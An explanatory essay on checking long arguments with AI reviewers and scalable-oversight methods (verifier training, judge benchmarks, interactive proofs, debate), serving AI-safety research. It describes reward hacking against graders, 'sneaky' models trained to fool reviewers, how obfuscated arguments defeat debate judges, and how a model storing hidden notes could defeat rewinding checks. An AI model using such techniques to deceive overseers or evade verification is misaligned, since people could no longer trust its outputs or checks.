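*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reviewer of proofs together with a model that writes them. DeepSeek started with proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). The reviewer listed the problems it found in a proof and gave a score s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score.

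This reward ignored the list of problems, so a reviewer that scored a bad proof 0 earned the full reward even if it had invented every problem. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems were real, and included its rating in the reviewer's reward. The reviewer's scores stayed as accurate as before, but the meta-verifier's average rating of the problems listed to support them rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

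DeepSeek then trained the author model to write proofs that the reviewer scored highly. As the author model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the reviewer needed new training examples. To label these, DeepSeek ran the reviewer on each new proof many times. If enough runs reported a problem that the meta-verifier confirmed, the proof was labelled with a low score. If no run produced a confirmed problem, the label was 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

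For each of the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times, and kept revising the best until one passed all 64 reviews or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 reviews, and that the model usually identified the real faults in its other proofs. This is encouraging, but the three contests had only 24 problems in total, and a competition proof is much shorter than a research paper.

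A later project, *ProofVerifier* (2026), also trains a reviewer of informal proofs, but it involves people more by using a large collection of human-audited examples.

### Leaving the logic to a solver

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model less to decide. The model extracts simple facts from a record of what an AI agent did and writes the user's requirements as formal rules. A solver, a program that applies fixed rules of logic, then checks whether the facts satisfy those requirements.

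In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris that costs at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The solver accepts the $750 total but rejects the booking because the hotel stay starts a day before the flight arrives.

The example also contains a mistranslation. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the arrival day, but the formal rule only requires it to start on or after that day. A stay starting on 20 March would pass, and the solver could not detect the mistake.

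Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over models that judged the records directly. The verdicts they treated as correct came from a vote among three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge in the main comparison. They would therefore have counted any mistake shared by all three models as correct.

A solver could reliably compare each load in a bridge report with its limit, but the language model would still have to decide whether the engineer had used the right kind of fatigue analysis.

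### Detecting an error and locating it

FindTheFlaws is a group of five datasets that Recchia and colleagues built from correct and flawed solutions, with expert notes on most of the errors. Four of the datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming. The fifth covers law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers and a grammar based on formal logic. The verdict scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when a reviewer passes flawed work or rejects correct work.

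| Subject | Verdict: best model | Verdict: expert | Named the error: best model | Named the error: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | – | 87% | – |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | – | 69% | – |

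The rows are only roughly comparable because the scores for law, surgery and Lojban are for single sentences and the others are for whole solutions. The human figures can also be misleading. The low score on the medical exam questions partly reflects disagreement among doctors, because one clinician's answers were compared with labels that drew on several clinicians.

Some models were good at judging whether a solution was correct but poor at explaining what was wrong with it. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but identified the error less often. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model explained the flaw in 40% of them, and the human experts did so in 26%. A reviewer that notices mistakes mainly because the conclusion looks wrong will do badly on such arguments.

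*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test in mathematics. The researchers collected 200 solutions that three leading models had written to recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. The researchers then tested 29 AI reviewers. A reviewer that passed everything would score 50 on the overall verdict.

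GPT-5 did best, scoring 89.7 for deciding whether a whole solution was correct. It scored 70.6 when the researchers asked it directly for the first wrong step, and 76.7 when they had it mark every step and took the first one it marked wrong. So GPT-5 sometimes rejected a flawed solution but misidentified the first wrong step.

Weaker reviewers passed almost every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. A ByteDance model accepted the step, but the human graders did not. Pandit and colleagues also found that models that were better at solving such problems were generally better reviewers. However, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a newer test of harder proofs, found that models rank differently at proving and at checking.

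Some AI reviewers are too lenient, and others are too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites one model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, and another that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The AI judge in *LemmaBench* (2026), a test based on current research mathematics, tended to reject proofs for imprecisions a human would consider insignificant.

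### Errors in published papers

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested models on real papers in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 83 papers from ten fields, with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The papers average about 13,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 17 or 18 images.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. The rest counted as false alarms, although some could have been real errors that nobody had recorded. Son and colleagues examined several cases with experts and thought that was unlikely.

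Performance depended heavily on the kind of error. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, which is weaker at mathematics, found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

Newer models have improved on the mathematical part of these results. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a test on SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in a single attempt, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had found 36.4% of SPOT's equation and proof errors in four attempts. Google's tool, which uses much more computation per paper, found 89.7%.

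The 89.7% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier overall figure of 21.1%, because the new test left out images, laboratory data and most fields. The new models may also have seen the retraction notices in training. A reviewer that makes more complaints is more likely to include the right one, so the share of errors found has to be read together with the number of false alarms.

False alarms can be very common. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three openly available models on the full text of articles from eight journals. All three flagged most of the articles as containing "clear errors", and Gemma 3 27B flagged nearly all of them. In a spot check, some of the alleged errors were not errors, some were trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and some were plausible. A journal editor could learn almost nothing from such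 a verdict, although a few items on the list of errors might be worth reading.

### The effect of length

To measure the effect of length alone, a test has to keep the subject and the difficulty of each step the same. Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graph of Verification*, came close to this with simple addition. They took a row of four-digit numbers, added each neighbouring pair to make a shorter row, and repeated this until one number was left. In about half of the puzzles they changed one digit of one result. A model then looked for the first error, either in the whole calculation at once or one addition at a time. These are the scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024:

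| Additions to check | Whole calculation at once | One addition at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| 6 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
| 15 | 46.3 | 98.1 |
| 28 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

The model could check any single addition but became unreliable when 15 appeared together. Its instructions were to examine each one, and its answers looked as though it had. Current models could easily check 28 additions, but they may have a similar limit at a greater length.

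Ordinary prose is harder to split up because a paragraph may depend on anything before it. Fang and colleagues had models check olympiad solutions one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs in view. With this method, Llama 3.3 70B located 57.0% of first errors, up from 30.9%, but accepted only 64.6% of the correct solutions, down from 90.0%.

False alarms, like errors, become more likely as an argument gets longer. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, independent of the other steps, it will reject about 63% of correct 100-step arguments.

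Checking pieces separately also hides some errors. In one Hard2Verify solution, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out. Every case it did include could have been correct, so checking them one by one would not reveal the omission. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that errors also spread, and that every step after a false claim may follow correctly from the one before. A reviewer that misses the false claim may have no later chance to notice it.

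### What a pass is worth

The chance that a passed argument is flawed depends on the share of flawed arguments the reviewer receives. Suppose 300 of 1,000 arguments are flawed, and the reviewer catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. It passes 60 flawed arguments and 630 sound ones, so about 9% of the arguments it passes are flawed, compared with 30% of those it received.

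If 900 of the 1,000 arguments are flawed, the same reviewer passes 180 flawed arguments and 90 sound ones, so two-thirds of what passes is flawed. Such a high share of flawed arguments is realistic for difficult work. In one round of *LemmaBench*, models correctly proved only 7% to 12.3% of 240 research-level statements.

A pass is worth even less if an AI system can keep trying, as with the million false proofs tried on two proof checkers. Suppose every candidate is flawed and each has a 0.2 chance of passing. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten passes is

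1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The user needs to know how many candidates the system tried. If all the candidates contain the same mistake, their chances are not independent and the figure will be lower.

Reviewing an argument several times can help, depending on how the reviews are combined. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 quick reviews by one small model, and the result was hardly better than a single review. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from about 60 to 71. Voting fails when most reviews miss the same error. If each of 16 independent reviews has a one-in-four chance of noticing an error, a majority will almost never notice it, but at least one review will notice it 99% of the time.

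This is why DeepSeek's procedure follows up any reported problem instead of taking a vote. But counting every report produces more false alarms. If each reading wrongly rejected 10% of sound proofs, independently, only about one sound proof in 850 would pass 64 readings. The method therefore works only if the reviewer very rarely reports false problems, or if something else filters them out.

### Do different models miss the same mistakes?

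In the example with ten candidates, adding a second reviewer with the same error rate would cut the chance of a false pass from 0.89 to about 0.34 if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, but models' mistakes are not.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same errors, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so users can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

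Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the cost for a panel of ten AI judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation. With n = 10 and r = 0.21 this gives about 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. However many judges with this correlation someone adds, the result never reaches 5. The correlation was stronger still among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

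*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent ones, and that the best single judge did better than the panel. When judges share so many errors, weaker ones can outvote the best without adding much new information.

Changing the type of reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models designed for making decisions and found that both tended to be wrong on the same items. One possible reason is that the human graders disagreed or followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the shared "errors" may not be errors. These panel studies mostly used short answers and texts, so reviewers' errors could be more or less correlated on long technical arguments.

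An author and a reviewer can share errors too. DeepSeek found that its author model, before special training, tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate reviewer easily found flaws. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so some of those errors were probably hard to see. Using a different model as reviewer is sensible, but it does not make the review independent.

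### Training against a reviewer

Training a model to pass a review may improve its work while making the review less reliable. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the reviewer can catch 90 of them. If training removes 81 of those 90 and none of the other 10, the model now makes only 19 errors, but the reviewer catches 9 of them, less than half. A reviewer's success rate on ordinary work is therefore a poor predictor of its success rate on work by a model that has trained against it.

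*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on medical and science questions. Models learned from the scores of either a weak AI grader, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, or a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. As training went on, the graders gave some of the new credit for criteria that the panel judged unmet. The stronger grader reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The panel also consisted of AI models, so the experiments could not detect mistakes it shared with the graders.

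To help its reviewer keep up with the model writing the proofs, DeepSeek retrained the reviewer on that model's latest proofs. This works for errors that at least a few of the many readings of a proof detect, but if every reading misses an error, the procedure labels the proof correct and the reviewer learns to approve similar proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

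A different approach is to search for the reviewer's weaknesses deliberately. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that a small reviewer would accept, a "helpful" model to write correct ones, and the reviewer to tell them apart. According to Recchia and colleagues, this made solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check, with a modest loss of accuracy. Nobody knows whether it would work for arguments that experts struggle to label. (Debate, in which two models argue before a judge, also sets models against each other.)

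### An expert in many subjects

A model that reviews medicine, law and programming appears to use a great deal of knowledge about each subject, even though using the same instructions for all three makes it look like a domain-independent checker.

The most direct evidence that finding errors takes more than logical skill comes from comparing surgery with Lojban, which textbooks and websites cover far less. Most models did about as well as clinicians on surgery, but only o3 matched the human expert on Lojban, and the others did significantly worse. Logical skill alone should have carried over from one subject to the other. It is less clear why o3 did well, since it may have learned more Lojban or may be better at working out unfamiliar rules.

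Son and colleagues found that models had trouble with specialised knowledge that is rare on the web, calculations that papers did not spell out, and the conventions of particular fields. They compared the models' mistakes to those of students who have misunderstood the material. Recchia and colleagues found that models ranked differently in programming than in science, which suggests that reviewing is not a single general skill.

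An AI reviewer is therefore better described as an expert in many subjects, with uneven knowledge. It can still be very useful to someone who knows none of those subjects, but a good score on medical questions is weak evidence about its reliability in reviewing bridge reports. Measuring that reliability requires testing it on bridge reports with known errors, and at present identifying those errors requires engineers.

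## Can a judge verify a long argument by examining only a small part of it?

A judge who has time to check only 100 steps of a 10,000-step argument could choose them at random. If exactly one step is wrong, the judge will find it 1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 9,500 steps, which is almost the whole argument.

Random sampling works well when errors are common. If 10% of the steps are wrong, a random sample of 100 will miss every error less than once in 30,000 tries. But one wrong step can ruin a deduction, and a dishonest author has no reason to include more. A judge who checks only a small sample therefore needs help. The author might have to write the argument in a form where any error shows up almost everywhere, an opponent might point to the error, or the argument might be one that only many errors could overturn.

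### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weaker verifier. Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* gives two requirements. The first, completeness, is that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true answer. The second, soundness, is that the verifier catches a lying prover with high probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Soundness here is a property of the checking method, not of an argument.

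Many interactive proofs use the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier confirm the total of an enormous number of values without adding them up. For a tiny example, take the function

g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3

The prover claims that its values add up to 16 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. (The values are 3, 3, 4 and 6.) All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. For example, 113 becomes 12.

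An honest prover starts by adding over y alone. This leaves a formula in one variable, g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 4X + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 must add up to 16. The verifier checks this, then replaces X with a random number from 0 to 100. The prover and verifier then do the same with y. The table shows what happens if the verifier picks 5 and then 7, with an honest prover and with one who claims the total is 17.

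| Step | Prover claims 16 (true) | Prover claims 17 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends a formula in X | 4X + 6 | 5X + 6 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 6 + 10 = 16, as claimed | 6 + 11 = 17, as claimed |
| Verifier picks 5 and works out the formula there | 26 | 31 |
| Prover sends a formula in Y | 10Y + 8 | 15Y + 8 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 8 + 18 = 26, as required | 8 + 23 = 31, as required |
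| Verifier picks 7 and works out the formula there | 78 | 113, which becomes 12 |
| Verifier calculates g(5, 7) without help | 78, so it accepts | 78, so it rejects |

The lying prover can't send 4X + 6, because its values don't add up to 17. Any other straight line agrees with 4X + 6 at no more than one of the 101 possible values of X. Unless the verifier picks that value, the prover has another false claim to defend in the next round. The prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each round, so the verifier accepts the false claim after two rounds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

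Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives a general upper limit on the probability that the verifier accepts a false total. The limit is the sum of the highest powers of each variable in g, divided by the size of the number system. Suppose g has 30 variables, none of them squared, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 10¹⁸. The sum being checked then has more than a billion terms, but the verifier reads only 30 short formulas and calculates g once. The probability of accepting a false total is at most about 3 in 10¹⁷.

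The same method works for logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x, so adding up the values of a formula counts the cases in which it is true. In 1990 Adi Shamir used this idea to prove that interactive proofs can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

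Shamir's prover might need that much time too. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes proofs in which the prover's work is feasible. A server can run a long calculation for a customer, who can then check the result in time roughly proportional to the length of the input. The customer needs to know arithmetic and the exact calculation, but not its purpose.

### Proofs that a verifier can spot-check

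In another approach, the prover writes down the whole proof in advance in a special form, and the verifier reads a few random places in it. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) showed how to convert formal proofs into such a form. The time needed to check a proof then depends on the logarithm of its length, and this logarithm only doubles when the length is squared.

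The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 1992, shows that a judge can check a proof by reading only a fixed number of its bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof written in the required form always passes. If the statement is false, any purported proof fails each check at least half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent checks is less than one in a million.

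The special form works by spreading errors out. Changing a line's slope changes its value on at least 100 of the 101 points. A probabilistically checkable proof likewise treats the original proof as a few values of a polynomial and lists many others. The lists for two different proofs then differ in a large share of places, and further random tests detect a list that isn't close to matching any polynomial.

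Ordinary prose can't be converted to this form because the conversion turns both the text and the rules of the argument into equations, which requires an exact statement and a fixed rule for every step. An engineer could store a bridge report in an error-correcting code to protect it from damage, but the code would preserve false sentences along with true ones.

Anyone who has a formal proof can check all of it by running a kernel. For the Riemann Hypothesis, a complete check took less than half an hour, so spot-checks would have saved little time. They are more useful when the full check takes a lot of computation or many people have to repeat it. Even then, as with a kernel, the guarantee covers only the formal statement. A spot-checking verifier may also accept a slightly flawed proof of a true statement.

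Many technical arguments also depend on human judgement, for example about whether a study's methods are adequate. Computer scientists represent this judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem do not hold for calculations that consult an oracle. The sum-check example suggests why. The claim concerned only the values 0 and 1, but the verifier finished by calculating g(5, 7). An inspector can say whether a weld is good (1) or bad (0), but cannot answer for a weld with the value 5.

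### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that, in theory, still works when the argument depends on human judgement. Two AI systems take turns making short statements in support of opposite answers, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing this game against each other.

Debate can narrow a long dispute to one step. Suppose debater A reports the result of a 10,000-step calculation and debater B says it is wrong. A states the intermediate result after step 5,000. If B rejects that figure, they move to the first half, and if B accepts it, they move to the second. They keep halving the disputed part until, after at most 14 rounds, a single step remains for the judge to check. If A lied about the final result, an honest B who knows the correct figure at each midpoint will always reach a wrong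 step.

Two perfect chess players could settle a dispute about whether a move wins by playing a single game, and the judge would only need to know the rules. Irving and colleagues show that debate between perfect players can settle any PSPACE question before a judge with realistic computing power. Without a debate, such a judge can settle only NP questions, whose answers are quick to check.

Whether the judge needs to know the subject depends on where the dispute ends. In a debate about the bridge report, B might object to the stress in one joint, A might trace it to a strain gauge, and B might reply that nobody had calibrated the gauge since 2019. Anyone can read the date on the calibration certificate. But if the debaters disagree about whether a gauge drifts much in seven years, the judge needs to know about gauges or has to rely on what the debaters say. (The evidence on how well real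 judges do belongs with the failures of non-expert oversight.)

### Obfuscated arguments

A perfect player may need more computing power than any real debater has. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this had caused serious trouble in debates between people about physics. A dishonest debater could often build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that nobody has a practical way to find.

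Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a dishonest debater says it is prime and offers two supporting claims:

- It has no factor from 2 up to some number X.
- It has no factor from X up to its square root.

A number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, so at least one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which claim to attack without finding a factor. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again. After about a thousand rounds they reach a claim about a single number, which is almost certainly true, and the judge decides for the dishonest debater.

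The judge can't solve this by believing a debater who says "there is an error somewhere, but I don't know where", because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument that is too long to search. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step anyone examines is fine.

Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof of the primality test is much easier than factoring the number. The physics arguments contained no such clue. Barnes and Christiano also describe a general method for constructing such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats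 this many times. If the answer is wrong, several of the claims will be false, but even the dishonest debater may not know which.

This result greatly lowered Barnes and Christiano's expectations of debate. They had extended debate's theoretical reach beyond PSPACE by letting debaters question copies of each other, and had hoped to verify arguments of almost any size as long as people could understand each step. They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for the debaters to search or if it would take many errors to make it fail.

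Barnes and Christiano also found that subject knowledge matters more than the theory suggests. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument in which a layperson could verify every step. The expert may rely on concepts that take years to learn or on a trained sense of which approach will work. When Barnes and Christiano did break honest physics arguments into small steps, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

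### Doubly-efficient debate

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024, debater A has to write out every step of the argument, debater B names one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. The dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example would have to write out more trial divisions than there are atoms in the universe. If an argument is short enough to write out in full, an honest opponent can search all of it for a wrong step.

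The name refers to the limited work that both the honest debater and the judge have to do. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and that debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T, and in the simplest version the judge makes only one.

This guarantee needs two strong assumptions. The first is that a complete argument of feasible length exists, so that people could in principle verify the answer by reading every step. The second is that the debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the first assumption leaves out problems that a very capable system can solve but can't explain in a checkable way, and that the second may credit AI systems with too much ability.

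People often disagree about a judgement, so another version of the method treats each judgement as a probability, such as the share of people who would say yes. It also requires that if none of these probabilities changes by more than a small amount δ, the probability of the argument's final answer changes by less than K × δ, where K is a fixed number. Averaging the answers in a survey meets this condition with a small K, but checking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd does not, because one changed answer reverses the result.

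The number of human judgements grows with K², and the published protocol's constants are so large that a disputed step requires about 20 million samples of human opinion even when K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean, with different constants. The honest side has at least a 60% chance of winning each debate, and repeating the debate can increase that chance. The theorem shows that longer arguments need not require more human judgement, but it doesn't provide a practical procedure.

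Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If debater B disputes the prediction, human raters examine the study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Most people can't judge a trial's methods, so the raters have to be trained. With untrained raters, the debate would reliably lead to the conclusion that untrained people would reach if they read everything.

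### Prover–estimator debate

Writing everything out is a high price, because it gives up debate's ability to explore only a small part of a huge argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep that ability. Their method changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks it into a few smaller claims.
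2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each claim is to be true. He doesn't have to find the false one.
3. Alice chooses a claim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a human to judge.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates are, but only if she gets the direction right. Bob also loses points if his estimates in one round don't fit those in the next.

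Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob can tell which. In the original form of debate, Bob would have to pick the false claim and fail nine times in ten. In this version, he can say that the answer is wrong and that each claim has a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

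Bob could also abuse this freedom by casting a little doubt on every part of a correct argument, so the method works only for stable arguments. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the claim they support has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. Overturning the majority would require flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

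A strict deduction from q claims is much less stable. If exactly one claim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, each has only a 1/q chance of being false, but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ equals q. The number of debates needed before training has a useful effect grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With ten claims per round and five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for the drug studies, where ρ is 4, but 100,000 for a strict deduction, as many as if Bob had picked claims at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

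Each debate needs only one human judgement, at the end, but Bob can need a lot of computation. The amount includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. With ten claims this factor is 2^30, or about a billion, so Alice has to break each claim into very few parts.

The guarantee is that a prover trained to the game's equilibrium will answer almost all questions correctly, if the prover can answer all the smaller claims and the argument is nearly always stable. This doesn't guarantee that the winner of a particular debate is right. If the argument is unstable, a correct answer may lose, but instability doesn't help a prover who is usually wrong.

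A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who have since joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Working with a single prover

Debate also requires two AI systems of similar ability, one of which tells the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic in *How to Avoid Debate* and use a single, untrusted prover. The prover lists the human answers to all the questions in the argument and proves interactively that the conclusion follows from them. The verifier then asks real people a random sample of the questions.

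The sample can be small if the argument is robust, meaning its conclusion stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers change. The prover then has to falsify more than that fraction to reach a false conclusion. If ε is 1%, a sample of 300 questions will expose a false answer about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can work for every argument, because a conclusion that depends on every answer can be verified only by checking them all.

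Someone has to know that the argument is robust before relying on the sample. If it is less robust than people think, a false conclusion can pass, whereas in prover–estimator debate an unstable argument may cause a correct answer to lose. Chen and colleagues' first example is a long legal contract, which may not be robust at all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, discussing contracts, note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

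Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer to make arguments more robust. This corrects individual mistakes but does little to reduce the number of answers a verifier must check. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 questions all being answered correctly, and three people answer each one. Two false answers to the same question, out of 3,000 answers in total, can still overturn the conclusion, so the verifier would have to check thousands of answers to have a good chance of finding one of them.

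*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the prover is software to reduce the verifier's other work. A prover that answers questions one after another can make later lies fit earlier ones. The verifier can prevent this by saving the AI model's state, asking a question, restoring the saved state and asking the next. The model then answers each question without any record of the others. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't restore.

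In a test with a simple image classifier in place of the human, the verifier needed about 76 answers, compared with up to 67 million for running the whole calculation. Guan and colleagues set the chance of accepting a false result at less than one in a trillion. Seventy-six random checks can be that reliable only if a false result requires roughly 30% of the answers to be wrong. Few technical arguments would still reach the right conclusion with so many errors. If a smaller fraction ε of wrong answers is enough to produce a false result, the number of checks rises in proportion to 1/ε.

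In all these cases, the prover's calculation must be exact, and the people who answer the sampled questions need the knowledge to answer them. If the questions are about welds, for example, the verifier needs fewer inspections, but someone who understands welds must still do them.

### A human verifier who makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) assumes that a claim is true or false whatever the human thinks, and that the human sometimes makes mistakes when checking it. All the methods so far that use human judgement treat that judgement as the standard of correctness. In the paper's method, a person questions an AI model about its claim, and each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset level, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

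One example is a conference schedule that an AI model says has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule breaks one of 100 requirements. Each check of a randomly chosen requirement has a 1% chance of finding the conflict, so the organiser needs 299 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. Checking every requirement once would take only 100 checks.

More checks also give the organiser more chances to reject a correct schedule by mistake. If the organiser carries out 99.9% of the checks correctly and the AI model always answers well, the theory guarantees only a 74% chance that a correct schedule will pass all 299 checks.

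The method works better when every check has a good chance of exposing any error. For example, a person can check the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices) by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results. If the product is wrong anywhere, the results will differ at least half the time. Five correctly performed checks, each with a new random column, therefore have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error. As in the sum-check protocol, the algebra makes a single mistake show up in many of the possible tests.

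Comparing two times in a schedule takes no special knowledge. Zhang and colleagues assume that expertise makes a person more likely to carry out harder checks correctly, but they tested the method only with AI models in both roles and did not measure human reliability. Someone also has to establish how often a check would expose a false claim, whatever the AI model says. Nobody knows that figure for a question such as "Why did you choose this fatigue analysis?"

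### Critics and networks of small arguments

In Marro and colleagues' scheme, people rule only on narrow disputes between AI models, and an answer counts as correct if it survives the critics. A critic can allege an error or complain that the answer is too obscure to check because it skips a critical step. If that complaint succeeds, the answer loses. The bridge report would lose this way for saying "By the usual fatigue analysis, the joints are adequate," even if nobody could show that the joints were unsafe.

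In a test of the scheme on mathematics with eight AI models, the models' rankings stayed much the same when weaker models replaced the human judges. This supports using the scheme for its intended purpose, comparing models. It is less evidence about any single answer, since an obfuscated argument with every step written out could survive because no critic could find the flaw. The judge also needs some mathematics to decide whether a counterexample refutes a lemma, though much less than is needed to find the counterexample.

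Another proposal would divide an argument into a network of small pieces, each containing one assumption or one step of reasoning. An AI system would predict whether human reviewers would agree with each piece, and those predictions would largely determine the network's score. People would review a sample of the pieces to test the predictions. The score could give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool, and the rules could allow only a short list of argument types, such as "every A is a B; this is an A; so this is a B".

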